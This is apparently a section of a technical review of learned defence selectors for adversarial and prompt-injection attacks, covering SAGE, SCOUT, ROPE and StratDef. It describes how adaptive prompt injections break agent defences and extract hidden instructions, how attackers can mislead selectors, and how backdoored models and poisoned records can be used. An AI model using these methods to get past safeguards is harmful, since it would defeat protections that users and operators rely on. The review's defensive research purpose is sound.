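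This selector would average 41.1%, compared with 42.1% for always using TRADES and 42.7% for the oracle. Most of the shortfall comes from ConvNeXt Tiny. The only other medium-sized convolutional architecture is ResNet-50, on which classic training did slightly better, so the selector chooses classic training for ConvNeXt Tiny and loses 12.5 points on average over its four versions. A selector that grouped ConvNeXt Tiny with the larger ConvNeXt Base would have avoided this. The exercise shows that a plausible choice of meta-features can make a selector worse than a fixed defence, but it covers only one crude rule and two defences, so it does not show that selection fails on new architectures in general.

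Meta-features that measure why a defence fails might work better than type and size. *SORA* (2026) studies fast adversarial training, which saves time by using weaker attacks during training. Its main risk is a sudden collapse, in which the model still resists the training attack but loses its robustness to stronger ones. The paper tracks how distorted the model's loss becomes with a measure called PertAlign, which stayed close to 1 for vision transformers but could fall to about 0.7 for ResNets. Earlier work had also found transformers less prone to collapse, so techniques that prevent it may help them less. A selector could take this measurement from a short trial run, even for an architecture missing from its history, but no study found for this report tests whether it would predict the best recipe.

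## What goes wrong when the training history is unrepresentative?

A selector can do worse than random choice when its training history lacks the attack it faces. SAGE did so on two of its four datasets, even though its average over nine attacks fell by only 1 to 6 points. Another problem is that records from real deployments contain results only for the defence the operator used. Reweighting can correct for this if operators have tried every defence in every kind of deployment. Using a fixed defence for unfamiliar inputs would limit some of the damage, but the reviewed studies offer little evidence that a selector can recognise such inputs.

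### Attacks missing from SAGE's history

Chen and colleagues removed CaFA from SAGE's history, then AutoPGD (the self-tuning version of PGD) as well, and then DeepFool too. After each removal, they rebuilt the performance matrix, retrained the selector and tested it on all nine attacks. The table shows the average macro F1 in per cent.

| Attacks withheld | UNSW-NB15 | WUSTL-IIoT | X-IIoTID | Edge-IIoT |
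|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.03 | 61.43 | 84.85 | 82.61 |
| CaFA | 84.08 | 57.26 | 83.74 | 79.72 |
| CaFA and AutoPGD | 83.99 | 61.71 | 83.25 | 77.98 |
| CaFA, AutoPGD and DeepFool | 79.50 | 57.78 | 80.85 | 81.40 |
| Single best defence, for comparison | 76.23 | 59.49 | 80.25 | 79.65 |

With three attacks missing, the averages fell by 1.2 to 5.5 points, and the paper's conclusion cites only the smallest fall. The scores on individual attacks fell much further. On WUSTL-IIoT, SAGE's score against DeepFool dropped from 36.24% to 0.99% when DeepFool was missing from the history. On Edge-IIoT, its score against CaFA dropped from 70.51% to 31.13% when CaFA was missing. (The 36.24% is lower than SAGE's score in the main results, so it may come from the run that withheld only CaFA and AutoPGD.)

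Both lower scores are worse than random choice, which scored 3.4% against DeepFool and 41.6% against CaFA on the same datasets. A selector like SAGE always picks one of its defences, even for an input unlike anything in its history. If its rule favours an unsuitable defence, it sends most unfamiliar inputs to that defence, whereas random choice spreads them over the portfolio. The overlap between SAGE's training and test records may have made this worse. The selector had trained on copies of the test records under other attacks, so it may have repeated the choice that suited those copies.

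The average hides these failures because each attack counts for only one ninth of it. A fall of 35 points against DeepFool lowers the average by 3.9 points. If half of all attacks used DeepFool, the same fall would lower it by almost 18 points. An attacker who noticed the weakness would have no reason to use any other attack. Gains against other attacks can also offset a failure. On Edge-IIoT, the loss against CaFA alone would have lowered the average by 4.4 points, but the average fell by only 2.9 because scores against the other eight attacks rose by an average of 1.7 points.

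Small falls in the average still matter when the selector's lead is small. With three attacks missing from the training history, SAGE's lead over the single best defence shrank from 8.8 to 3.3 points on UNSW-NB15, from 4.6 to 0.6 on X-IIoTID and from 3.0 to 1.8 on Edge-IIoT. On WUSTL-IIoT, SAGE went from 1.9 points ahead to 1.7 behind. The comparison somewhat favours the single best defence, because the researchers chose it using all nine attacks. A fair test would choose that defence from the reduced history too.

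A missing attack does not always cause this much harm. Withholding CaFA on UNSW-NB15 lowered the average by less than 1 point. If the scores against the other attacks stayed the same, SAGE's score against CaFA fell only from 95% to about 87%. On WUSTL-IIoT, the average rose by 4.5 points when the researchers withheld AutoPGD as well as CaFA, and it is hard to see why losing those records would help. Retraining alone may move the average by several points, so interpreting falls of this size would require repeated runs.

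Withholding AutoPGD was a weak test because five closely related attacks (PGD, BIM and three versions of FGSM) remained in the training history. Removing it changed the average by less than 2 points on the other three datasets. To test SAGE against an unfamiliar attack of this type, the researchers would have to withhold all six at once.

### Gaps and wrong proportions in SCOUT's anchors

SCOUT keeps part of its history outside the trained model, as every detector's results on 400 labelled anchor inputs. Zhang and colleagues stress-tested this set by shrinking it, with three random subsets at each reduced size, and by removing all anchors in the "hidden" category. They left the predictor unchanged, which had already trained on examples from every attack category. The tests therefore can't show how SCOUT would handle an attack family missing from both the anchors and the predictor's training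 data.

Other results suggest that SCOUT depends on the anchors less than its design implies. When the vote weights ignored the ten nearest anchors and used only each detector's accuracy over the whole set, SCOUT missed 18 attacks instead of 16. With anchor records in its prompt, an untrained version of the predictor was 65.5% accurate at forecasting whether the light detectors would be correct, and without them it was 64.9% accurate. SCOUT may therefore tolerate a poor anchor set fairly well, but only because much of the information it uses is in the predictor, which is harder to update than the anchors.

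The anchors cover some attacks poorly. For 67% of attacks in SCOUT-450, the ten nearest anchors included at least one of the same attack type, and the rate was lower for the three rarest types. The rate for benign requests was 99%, but this means little because the published error rates imply that about 170 of the 400 anchors are benign, so ten random anchors would include a benign one 99.6% of the time.

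Zhang and colleagues write that when an input is far from every anchor, SCOUT relies on each detector's overall accuracy instead. But their formula gives the ten nearest anchors 60% of the weight however distant they are. The method would behave as they describe if this share shrank as the anchors got farther away.

A training history can also contain every kind of case but in the wrong proportions. More than half of SCOUT's anchors are attacks, far more than in ordinary traffic, and this affects which detectors look good. On SCOUT-450, which has almost the same mix, Attention Tracker and AlignSentinel are about equally accurate, at 65.8% and 66.4%. Attention Tracker catches 93% of attacks but blocks 70% of benign requests, while AlignSentinel catches 56% and blocks about 20%. If only 1 request in 100 were an attack, their accuracies would be about 30% and 80%, but a selector that based its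 vote weights on accuracy on SCOUT-450 would still weight them about equally.

Operators could correct this by measuring each detector's accuracy separately on attacks and benign requests, then weighting the two results by the proportions of attacks and benign requests they expect. Zhang and colleagues recommend setting SCOUT's threshold on a small labelled sample from the deployment, and the same sample could help estimate those proportions.

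### Records that show only the defence in use

The selectors discussed so far learned from experiments in which researchers ran every defence on the same cases. Operators usually can't do this, so an operator who used defence A learns whether A failed, but not whether B would have. We found no study that trains a defence selector on records from real deployments, but anyone who did so would face this problem.

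Suppose 200 deployments each used one of two defences, and some were breached. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Low-threat deployments | High-threat deployments | All deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 8 of 80 (10%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Defence B | 1 of 20 (5%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 41 of 100 (41%) |

Defence B has a lower breach rate than defence A in both threat groups. If the groups count equally, the rates are 27.5% for B and 35% for A. A looks twice as good as B overall only because operators mostly used B where the threat was high. A selector without the threat level as a meta-feature would learn to choose A everywhere.

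The misleading overall comparison also looks more certain than the corrected one. The overall difference of 21 points is more than three times its standard error, while the corrected difference of 7.5 points is only slightly larger than its standard error. Collecting more records in the same way would make the misleading result look even more certain.

### Reweighting the records

Inverse-propensity weighting makes the same correction record by record. The propensity is the probability that an operator used a particular defence, given what was known about the deployment. Each record then counts as one divided by its propensity, so rare choices count for more:

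estimated breach rate of defence *a* = (1/*n*) Σ *y*ᵢ / *p*(*a* | *g*ᵢ)

The sum covers only the deployments that used *a*, while *n* is the total number of deployments. *y*ᵢ is 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise, and *p*(*a* | *g*ᵢ) is the propensity of *a* in the deployment's group *g*ᵢ.

In the example, operators used A in 80% of low-threat deployments and 20% of high-threat ones. Dividing A's breaches by these rates gives 8/0.8 + 12/0.2 = 70 out of 200, or 35%. The same calculation for B gives 1/0.2 + 40/0.8 = 55 out of 200, or 27.5%. This method can also evaluate a selector before anyone deploys it, by summing over only the records in which the operator happened to use the defence that the selector would have chosen.

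The method fails if operators never tried a defence in some group. Suppose all 100 low-threat deployments had used A. With no low-threat records for B to add, the formula would give B a breach rate of (40/0.8)/200 = 25%, as if B were never breached at low threat. The records would fit any breach rate for B between 25% and 75%, and no statistical method could narrow that range without further assumptions.

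Very rare choices cause nearly as much trouble. If only one low-threat deployment in 100 had used B, that deployment would be weighted as 100, and whether it was breached would move the estimate by 50 points. Analysts often cap the weights to prevent such jumps, but capping brings back some of the original bias.

Weighting also can't correct for unrecorded reasons for choosing a defence. If operators gave B to the high-threat deployments that were already under attack, B's 50% breach rate partly reflects those attacks. Dividing by a propensity based on threat level alone would leave this bias in place.

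Using a selector can widen the gaps in its training history. Once it regularly selects defence A for low-threat deployments, nearly all new records from those deployments will be about A. If that choice was wrong, the new records will contain little evidence against it.

### Few cases, copies, old records and hidden failures

With too few past cases, one unusual result can decide the choice. SCOUT has this problem on a small scale because it measures each detector's local accuracy on ten anchors. If a detector's true accuracy is 65%, that measurement has a standard error of 15 percentage points. SCOUT reduces the noise by mixing in the detector's accuracy on all 400 anchors. When Zhang and colleagues left this out, missed attacks rose from 16 to 19. For a selector that chooses per dataset, one check is to remove one past dataset at a time and retrain. If the selector's choice for the new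 deployment keeps changing, the history is too small to support that choice.

If a training history contains near-duplicates, one kind of case counts several times. Six of the nine attacks in SAGE's history are versions of FGSM or PGD, so a defence's average score depends mostly on how well it does against those two. If the six together had the same weight as each of the other three attacks (DeepFool, ZOO and CaFA), SAGE's lead over TRADES on WUSTL-IIoT would grow from 1.9 points to almost 12 (58.5% against 46.8%).

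Most of that larger lead comes from DeepFool, and another fixed defence might have beaten TRADES under the new weights. But the example shows how much a result can depend on which attacks have several published versions. An operator can check for this by putting attacks in the same group when each defence scores nearly the same against all of them, then weighting each group by how likely its attacks seem in practice.

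Records become stale when attacks, defences or traffic change. A company may update the language model behind a judge while the selector's weights are still based on the old version. The usual sign is a growing gap between a defence's recent results and its recorded ones. Refreshing SCOUT's records for GPT-4o would mean running the judge on 400 anchors, which takes about ten minutes at 1.5 seconds each. Adversarial training may require training the defences again and repeating every attack. Discarding old records is easier but leaves fewer cases, so gradually reducing the weight of old records may be better.

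Unreported failures are harder to notice because they look like successes. Zhang and colleagues tested SCOUT's predictor by itself as a detector on 1,000 requests from the IPI benchmark. The published rates imply that it raised 126 alarms, 125 of them correct, but missed 375 of the 500 attacks. An operator who checked only the alarms would conclude that the detector was right 99% of the time.

Reviewing a random sample of the requests that passed would reveal the problem, but the sample must be large when attacks are rare. If 1 request in 100 were an attack, someone would have to review about 400 passed requests for a 95% chance of finding at least one missed attack. Missed attacks also distort comparisons between defences. If two defences each fail in 20% of deployments, but operators discover only half of one defence's failures and all of the other's, the first will appear to fail half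 as often. An attacker could also corrupt the records deliberately.

A training history can be complete but measure the wrong thing. In *SecFid*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out that a language model can avoid carrying out an injected instruction either by treating the text as ordinary data or by suppressing it, which loses content the user may need. A benchmark that checks only whether the model carried out the instruction counts both as successes. A selector trained on such results could learn to prefer defences that delete part of the user's material.

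### Falling back on unfamiliar cases

One remedy is to use the single best defence whenever a case looks unfamiliar. On Edge-IIoT, when CaFA was missing from the training history, the single best defence scored 55.2% against CaFA, compared with SAGE's 31.1%. If SAGE had recognised every CaFA record as unfamiliar and used that defence, its average would have risen from 79.7% to roughly 82.4%, almost as high as with the full history.

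The same remedy would have barely helped against DeepFool on WUSTL-IIoT, where TRADES scored only 2.1%. The oracle scored 64%, so the portfolio contained useful defences, but neither the selector nor the fallback would have used them. An operator may therefore prefer a fallback with a better worst case.

Falling back to the single best defence also hurts performance when a familiar input is mistaken for a new one. On Edge-IIoT, with CaFA missing from the training history, SAGE scored 24 points below the single best defence on CaFA but about 3 points above it on the other attacks. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, a novelty detector that catches half of them improves the overall result as long as it wrongly flags fewer than 43% of familiar inputs. If only 1% are unfamiliar, the limit falls to about 4%. A crude detector may therefore be good enough during an attack campaign but harmful in normal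 use.

Most novelty detectors measure how far an input is from past cases or how uncertain the selector is. Lorenz and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 suggest that changes as small as DeepFool's are hard to detect this way. SAGE uses both distance and uncertainty to choose its training records, but Chen and colleagues do not test whether either could be used to decide when to fall back to the single best defence during use. They could test this with their existing data by falling back whenever the selector's highest predicted probability is below some threshold.

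Zhang and colleagues expect SCOUT to fall back on the judge when an input is far from every anchor, because the predictor should then rate no light detector as reliable. They write that SCOUT consults the judge more on IHEval, where most of its light detectors perform close to chance. But with GPT-4o as the judge, SCOUT sent it only 45% of IHEval requests, compared with 57% of SCOUT-450 requests. The unfamiliar data therefore did not trigger the fallback as intended, and SCOUT missed far more attacks than the judge alone, though it also blocked fewer harmless requests.

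The rule for consulting the judge may explain this. SCOUT skips the judge when the predictor forecasts that the judge will be wrong. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the total running time suggests that SCOUT consulted it for well over half of the IHEval requests. The light detectors' votes do not depend on the judge, so if the portfolio was the same in both runs, the predictor's forecasts about the judge must have caused the difference. Such a fallback is only as reliable as the predictor, which is least reliable on unfamiliar data. A separate novelty check that always sent unfamiliar requests to the judge would avoid relying on the predictor for them, but it would also pass on the judge's false alarms.

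SCOUT can give operators one warning without any labels, because it predicts how long each detector will take and can compare that with the actual time. On SCOUT-450, its predicted total was off by about 2.5%, but on the outside benchmarks it was too low by up to 29%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the underestimate to longer inputs and slower judges. A growing error would indicate that the traffic or the system had changed, but not whether the choice of detectors had become worse.

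### Leaving the decision open

A selector can also abstain, for instance by holding an email until a person has checked it. This is reasonable when a delay does little harm, but a network detector that holds up traffic may cause an outage. Judging such a system requires both the share of cases it decides and its error rate on those cases, because a selector could avoid almost all errors by abstaining on almost every case.

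Agreement between detectors is an imperfect sign that SCOUT can safely decide without the judge. Among the 90 requests in SCOUT-450 that contained no instructions beyond the user's own goal, SCOUT settled 37 without the judge and got 9 wrong. It used the judge for the other 53 and got 1 wrong. Five of the seven light detectors were trained on the same data, so they may have agreed because they learned the same mistakes. More varied training data would make their agreement stronger evidence that they are right.

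### Trying other defences on purpose

An operator could fill in the missing results with deliberate trials, for example by assigning a random 10% of low-threat deployments to B, even if A currently looks better. The propensity is then known exactly, and no group is left without records of B. Apollon does something similar for individual inputs, since its random draws occasionally favour a classifier with few results. None of the studies found for this report measures how much such trials improve a defence selector's choices.

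Trials may need many deployments. If the true breach rates in low-threat deployments were 10% for A and 5% for B, an operator would need about 430 deployments with each defence for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Trials can also cause real breaches. In the high-threat group of the example, moving 20 deployments from B to A would cause two more breaches on average. An operator might limit trials to low-threat deployments, but those trials would provide no evidence about high-threat ones.

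An operator can test other detectors without putting anyone at risk if they only read the input. The operator runs them in the background on a random sample of requests and records their results, but acts only on the result of the usual defence. This is practical because running all of SCOUT's light detectors takes about 0.06 seconds per request, though someone still has to find out which requests were attacks. Background testing works less well for defences that change what happens next, such as one that rewrites an email before an assistant reads it, because the outcome depends on how the assistant responds to the changed text. Simulated attacks can fill those gaps in the performance matrix, but only for attacks that the operator already knows how to run.

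## What happens when the attacker adapts to the defences or to the selector?

An attacker who adapts can make a selector's training history misleading, even if every measurement in it is accurate. In one 2026 comparison, prompt-injection defences that stopped most fixed attacks failed against up to half of the attacks that adapted to them. A selector trained on the fixed attacks could therefore prefer the wrong defences. The attacker can also target the selector itself, because anyone who shapes the input may influence which defence it picks. The system may then do worse than with one fixed defence. No study found for this report tests a strong attack on a learned defence selector. Results from malware detection suggest that switching between models at random gives only limited protection. ROPE, a 2026 defence for language-model agents, chooses its rules from trusted text alone, which keeps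 the attacker's input from influencing the choice, but it blocks some legitimate tasks.

### Labels from fixed attacks

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven defences for agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or banking software. They tested each defence against static attacks, which used fixed templates, and adaptive attacks, which revised the injected text after observing how the defended agent behaved. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the injected task. For each defence, the researchers recorded the highest success rate reached by any static attack and by any adaptive attack.

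With Qwen3-4B as the agent, this highest rate averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. With a Llama model, adaptive attacks raised it by 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were among the best defences against static attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against this group up to 50% of the time.

The true effect of adaptation may be smaller. The static rates cover 420 cases, but the adaptive rates cover only 40, which He and colleagues call a "vulnerable subset". If those 40 were easier to attack than the rest, that accounts for part of the increase. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would show whether they were. A rate of 50% on 40 cases has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

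Even a moderate effect from adaptation can change which defence should be labelled best. Suppose static attacks succeed 5% of the time against defence A and 20% against defence B, while adaptive attacks succeed 50% of the time against A and 30% against B. A selector trained on the static results learns to choose A, so adaptive attacks succeed 20 percentage points more often than they would against B. A held-out-group test that used the same static attacks would not reveal the mistake, because A is the better defence against those attacks.

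Labels also depend on how long the attacker keeps trying. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested nine configurations, one of them without any defence, that were meant to keep a language model from revealing three secrets in its hidden instructions. An automated attacker made ten attempts per round and learned from the responses. The researchers scored leaks from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret and smaller amounts for other parts of the instructions. After 25 rounds, no defended configuration had leaked more than 0.7. In longer runs, five of the defences reached 0.9:

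| Defence | Round in which the score reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Giving the operator's instructions priority | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 |

A history based on 25 rounds would list all five defences as unbroken, one based on 100 rounds would list some as broken and others as unbroken, and one based on 300 would list all five as broken. The attacker's effort therefore belongs in the performance matrix along with the result. The paper appears to report one long run for each defence, so small differences, such as 39 versus 49 rounds, may be due to chance.

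The paper's main conclusion is that only output filtering remained effective. The filter is ordinary code that blocks any response containing parts of the hidden instructions. Nothing leaked in six runs of 500 rounds, three with the filter alone and three with the other defences added. (The paper gives the total as 15,000 attacks, though six runs of 5,000 attacks make 30,000.) But the leak score counted secrets and phrases in their original wording, which is nearly the same thing the filter blocked. A score of zero was therefore almost guaranteed, and it does not show whether secrets leaked in an altered form.

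Combining all the defences except the output filter also worked better than the paper's conclusion suggests. This combination leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the highest score was 0.1, too low for even one secret to have been revealed. Most of the researchers work at Swept AI, whose testing tools the paper recommends.

### Image defences after stronger tests

Image classification has a longer record of such reversals. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them. Nearly all the developers had already tested their defences with adaptive attacks, but a common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

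No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be fully automated. This is a serious problem for anyone building a performance matrix, since the usual method, as in SAGE, is to run the same attacks on every defence. Reliable labels would require an expert to study each defence in the portfolio. A good attack on one defence might then work on many datasets, so the expert would not have to start again for each.

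Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, show how much stronger tests can change a ranking. They re-evaluated nine defences that adjust either the image or the model each time the classifier runs. For the eight results that use the same perturbation budget on CIFAR-10, Kendall's correlation between the published and the re-evaluated accuracies is 0.5. The defence with the second-highest published accuracy, 69.7%, fell to 33.7% and sixth place. Another fell from 65.1% to 12.6%. The defences protect different networks, so the published ranking does not cleanly compare the methods, but someone collecting published results would have used it.

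Each defence was added to an existing classifier. All nine published accuracies were higher than what Croce and colleagues measured for the classifier alone, so a selector trained on the published figures would have learned to always add a defence. In the re-evaluation, four of the nine lowered the classifier's accuracy by 1 to 5.5 points, and a fifth made no difference. All nine slowed the classifier, by a factor of 2 to 518. The re-evaluated accuracies are upper limits, because a better attack could lower them further.

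Adversarial training is still an exception. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that it remains robust in practice but scales poorly to large models. If adaptive tests eliminate most other defences in a portfolio, a selector may have little to choose from except versions of adversarial training. In the earlier comparison of two such versions on forty networks, perfect selection gained only 0.6 points over always using TRADES.

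### A game with two defences

An attacker could still influence the selector's choice of defence even if the labels were better. In this invented example, the attacker can use attack X or attack Y, and the figures are percentage accuracy under attack. The last column gives the lower of the two figures, which is the accuracy the operator gets if the attacker picks the more damaging attack.

| | Attack X | Attack Y | Guaranteed |
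|---|---|---|---|
| Always defence 1 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Always defence 2 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Perfect selection | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Random mixing, 40% defence 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Selector that the attacker can mislead | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Perfect selection uses defence 1 against X and defence 2 against Y, so the attacker's best option is Y, which leaves accuracy of 70. With random mixing, the operator chooses a defence at random, regardless of the input. If the operator uses defence 1 with probability *p*, accuracy is 30 + 50*p* under X and 70 − 50*p* under Y. Both are 50 at *p* = 0.4, and any other *p* lowers accuracy under one of the attacks.

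If the attacker can make Y look like X, the selector chooses defence 1 and accuracy drops to 20. That is 10 points worse than always using defence 2, even though the same selector might score 80 and 70 against ordinary attacks.

If the attacker misleads the selector only some of the time, accuracy falls in between. If the selector still picks the right defence against Y with probability *r*, accuracy under Y is 20 + 50*r*, so *r* must exceed 0.6 for selection to beat random mixing. Under X, the probability must exceed 0.4. The selector has to exceed these thresholds while the attacker is trying to mislead it. The attacker may be unable to reach the worst case in practice, because changes that mislead the selector could weaken the attack on the defence.

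Random mixing has a different weakness if the attacker can try again. An input that beats only defence 1 succeeds 40% of the time, so if each attempt gets a new draw, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. With unlimited attempts, every input that beats either defence eventually succeeds. Under Y, at least 80% of inputs beat defence 1, so accuracy falls to 20% or lower, again worse than always using defence 2.

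There is almost no evidence about where the published selectors fall in this range. The adaptive attacks on AMDS were too weak to show where it falls, and the tests of SAGE and SCOUT did not include an attacker who targeted the selector. SCOUT may be especially exposed because its predictor is a language model that reads the untrusted text, so an injection could in principle target the predictor as well as the assistant.

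### StratDef and other moving targets

Rashid and Such (2022), in *StratDef*, applied random mixing to malware detection. They trained decision trees, neural networks and other models, some with adversarial training, and scored each one against simulated attackers of different strengths. For each threat level, StratDef keeps either the five best models or the best one of each type. For each file, it picks one of these models at random and returns that model's prediction.

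The probabilities depend on the expected threat level, not on the file, so an attacker cannot influence which model is drawn by changing the file. The researchers compared three ways of setting them. The simplest gives every model the same probability. The second ranks the models, so with four models the best would get a probability of 4/10 and the worst 1/10. The third solves a larger version of the game above, in which the attacker responds to the defender's probabilities and the outcome also depends on accuracy on ordinary files.

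Under the strongest attacker, StratDef scored up to 52.6% accuracy on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps, and 100% on SLEIPNIR, a collection of Windows programs. On DREBIN, an undefended neural network scored 7% and majority voting scored at most 30%. However, some single models with heavy adversarial training exceeded 50% on DREBIN and 90% on SLEIPNIR, so StratDef's lead over the best fixed choice on DREBIN was less than 3 points. The researchers devised and tested StratDef's strategies on the same sets of attacks, which probably inflates its results, though the adversarially trained models had learned from the same pool of attacks.

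Assigning equal probabilities did worse than the other two methods. The game-theoretic method did slightly better than ranking, but it sometimes put all the probability on one model, which turns StratDef into a fixed defence. That choice makes sense when one model is best against every attack, because mixing would only add weaker models.

In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023), the same researchers later tested StratDef and three other moving-target defences, which keep changing the models that produce their answers. The attackers did not know that the target used such a defence. Some altered malware to fool their own substitute models. Up to 96% of the samples that fooled enough of these substitutes also fooled the weakest defences on DREBIN and on AndroZoo, a newer Android collection. On SLEIPNIR, where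 attackers could make fewer kinds of changes, the highest rate was 42%.

StratDef was usually among the hardest defences to evade, with an evasion rate below 1% on AndroZoo. But it lost much of this protection when attackers could query the detector repeatedly and refine their samples. Across all the defences tested, including ordinary ones, attackers who knew only the detector's answers evaded detection an average of 72% of the time on DREBIN, 69% on SLEIPNIR and 90% on AndroZoo. Most defences failed within 150 queries.

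Rashid and Such also submitted successful samples 100 times each to measure how much StratDef's random choice of model helped. In the attacks prepared on substitute models, samples that had evaded StratDef once did so again 95% of the time on DREBIN, 65% on AndroZoo and 53% on SLEIPNIR. On DREBIN, a successful sample therefore fooled nearly all the models that StratDef was likely to choose. Mixing models can add little protection when they share weaknesses, so the researchers recommend combining models of different types.

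Two of the other defences hardly changed, and one of them, MTDeep, had ended up using a single model. A third, Morphence, rebuilds its models after a set number of queries, and the researchers could estimate that number from its outputs. The researchers advise against letting users' behaviour alone decide when a defence changes. A selector that chooses a defence from each input goes further against this advice, because the user supplies the information that determines the choice.

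### A router that reads only trusted text

A selector could also ignore everything the attacker can write. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to protecting agents from prompt injection. Like a learned defence selector, ROPE's router must choose for each new case without letting the attacker influence the choice. But the router is a general language model that does not learn from past cases, and it chooses rules instead of defences.

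Before the agent starts a task, the router reads the user's request and account details, along with a reviewed list of sensitive tool settings, such as the recipient of a payment. For each setting, it either keeps or replaces the default rule about where the value may come from. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a document that Lily emailed and send her the summary. The router can permit addresses from Lily's authenticated emails. An address that appears only inside the document does not qualify, since someone else may have put it there. When the agent tries to send the summary, ordinary code, rather than a language model, checks the address against the rule.

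The researchers prove that a value found only in text the attacker can write never reaches a setting whose rule requires a trusted origin. The proof rests on three assumptions:

1. The platform's information about who wrote each item is truthful.
2. The user's own records contain only values from trusted sources.
3. The list of sensitive tools and settings is complete.

The second assumption could fail during a task if the agent wrote an attacker's value into the records and read it back later. The paper therefore also proves that ROPE keeps the assumption true, as long as the rule for writing to a record is at least as strict as every rule that later relies on that record. It also shows that rewording an injection cannot change ROPE's decision about a given value, although it can change what the agent tries to do.

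The proof does not establish that the router picks the right rule. It also does not cover settings that the router leaves unrestricted, such as the wording of a message, or rule out an injection that makes the agent misuse a trusted value. The failures in the experiments match these limits. Of 51 successful static attacks across two benchmarks, 23 affected only what the agent told the user, 21 put harmful content into a message to a legitimate recipient, and 7 involved a value that the user had left for untrusted text to supply.

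On AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 attack cases, the static attack succeeded against ROPE 0.2% to 0.3% of the time, depending on the agent's model. Attacks optimised against the running defence barely raised that rate. Of the other defences, DRIFT was the best at preserving useful work while stopping attacks, but optimised attacks raised the success rate against it from 7.1% to 28.5% with one model.

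Ma and colleagues also compared the router against fixed rules, which is equivalent to comparing a selector against the single best defence. The table shows results on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, under the static attack. The task counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Source of the rules | Tasks completed without an attack (of 60) | Attack success rate, % |
|---|---|---|
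| No defence | 28 | 49.6 |
| Most permissive rules for every task | 21 | 30.6 |
| Router using Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 0.3 |
| Routers using three cheaper models | 12–14 | 1.6–5.8 |
| Default rules for every task | 15 | 0.0 |
| Strictest rules for every task | 11 | 0.0 |

Keeping untrusted text away from a router protects it from manipulation, but the router can still make mistakes. The best router completed seven more tasks than the default rules and let through very few attacks. The cheaper routers completed fewer tasks than the default rules and let through more attacks, so an operator who could not afford the best router would have done better with the default rules.

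An operator can limit the damage by ignoring every change that loosens a default rule. This reduced attack success to zero with all the routers, but the cheaper ones then completed only 9 to 11 tasks. ROPE also refuses some legitimate actions by design. For example, it would not pay an electricity bill because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill, where an attacker could have changed it.

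A defence selector built this way would have a similar limitation. In the two-defence game, a selector that reads only trusted information cannot use the input to distinguish X from Y. Unless the trusted information happens to indicate which attack is likely, the selector can guarantee no more than the 50 that random mixing guarantees. It could still choose well between deployments that need different defences, where the useful information does not come from the attacker.

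### False records in the training history

An attacker who cannot reach the selector in use may still be able to corrupt its training data. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies*, discuss this risk for meta-learners that recommend a model for a new task. Each training example for such a system consists of a whole dataset, a model and the model's results, so an attacker who wanted to make the recommendations worse would have to publish convincing versions of all three. Rezaei and Liu expect a good meta-learner to overcome such an attack by trying other models.

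They consider a second possibility more practical. The attacker publishes a model with a backdoor, which performs well until a hidden trigger appears in the input. The attacker then adds false records that lead the meta-learner to recommend that model. Testing the recommended model on new data, as ReLATE+ does with its three candidates, would catch a model that performs badly but probably not one with a backdoor.

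Rezaei and Liu present no experiment and found no earlier paper on the security of meta-learning. They doubt that attackers could mislead a meta-learner through its inputs, because companies normally use such systems internally. That argument might apply to a selector that chooses once per dataset, but not to one that reads every incoming record or email. None of the studies found for this report measures how easily false records could change a learned defence selector's choices.

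A calculation suggests that a few false records could change which defence a selector prefers when its history is small. Suppose the history contains 20 deployments, in which defence A averages 70% accuracy and defence B averages 60%. If the selector compares average accuracy, A's total lead is 200 percentage points. Each false record that gives A 0% and B 100% removes 100 of those points, so three put B ahead. If the selector counts wins instead, and A won 14 of the 20 deployments, it takes nine false records to put B ahead. Recording only the winner discards the margins but limits the influence of any single record. Capping extreme differences in accuracy would be a compromise.

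Attackers may not need to falsify anything if the selector keeps learning from live traffic. In the two-defence game, an attacker could use only X for a while. The records would then correctly show defence 1 ahead of defence 2, by 80% to 30%, and the selector would learn to prefer defence 1. When the attacker switched to Y, accuracy would fall to 20% until the selector had learned from enough new failures. Checking where the records came from would not help, because they would all be genuine. Regular tests with currently rare attacks would keep evidence about Y in the history.
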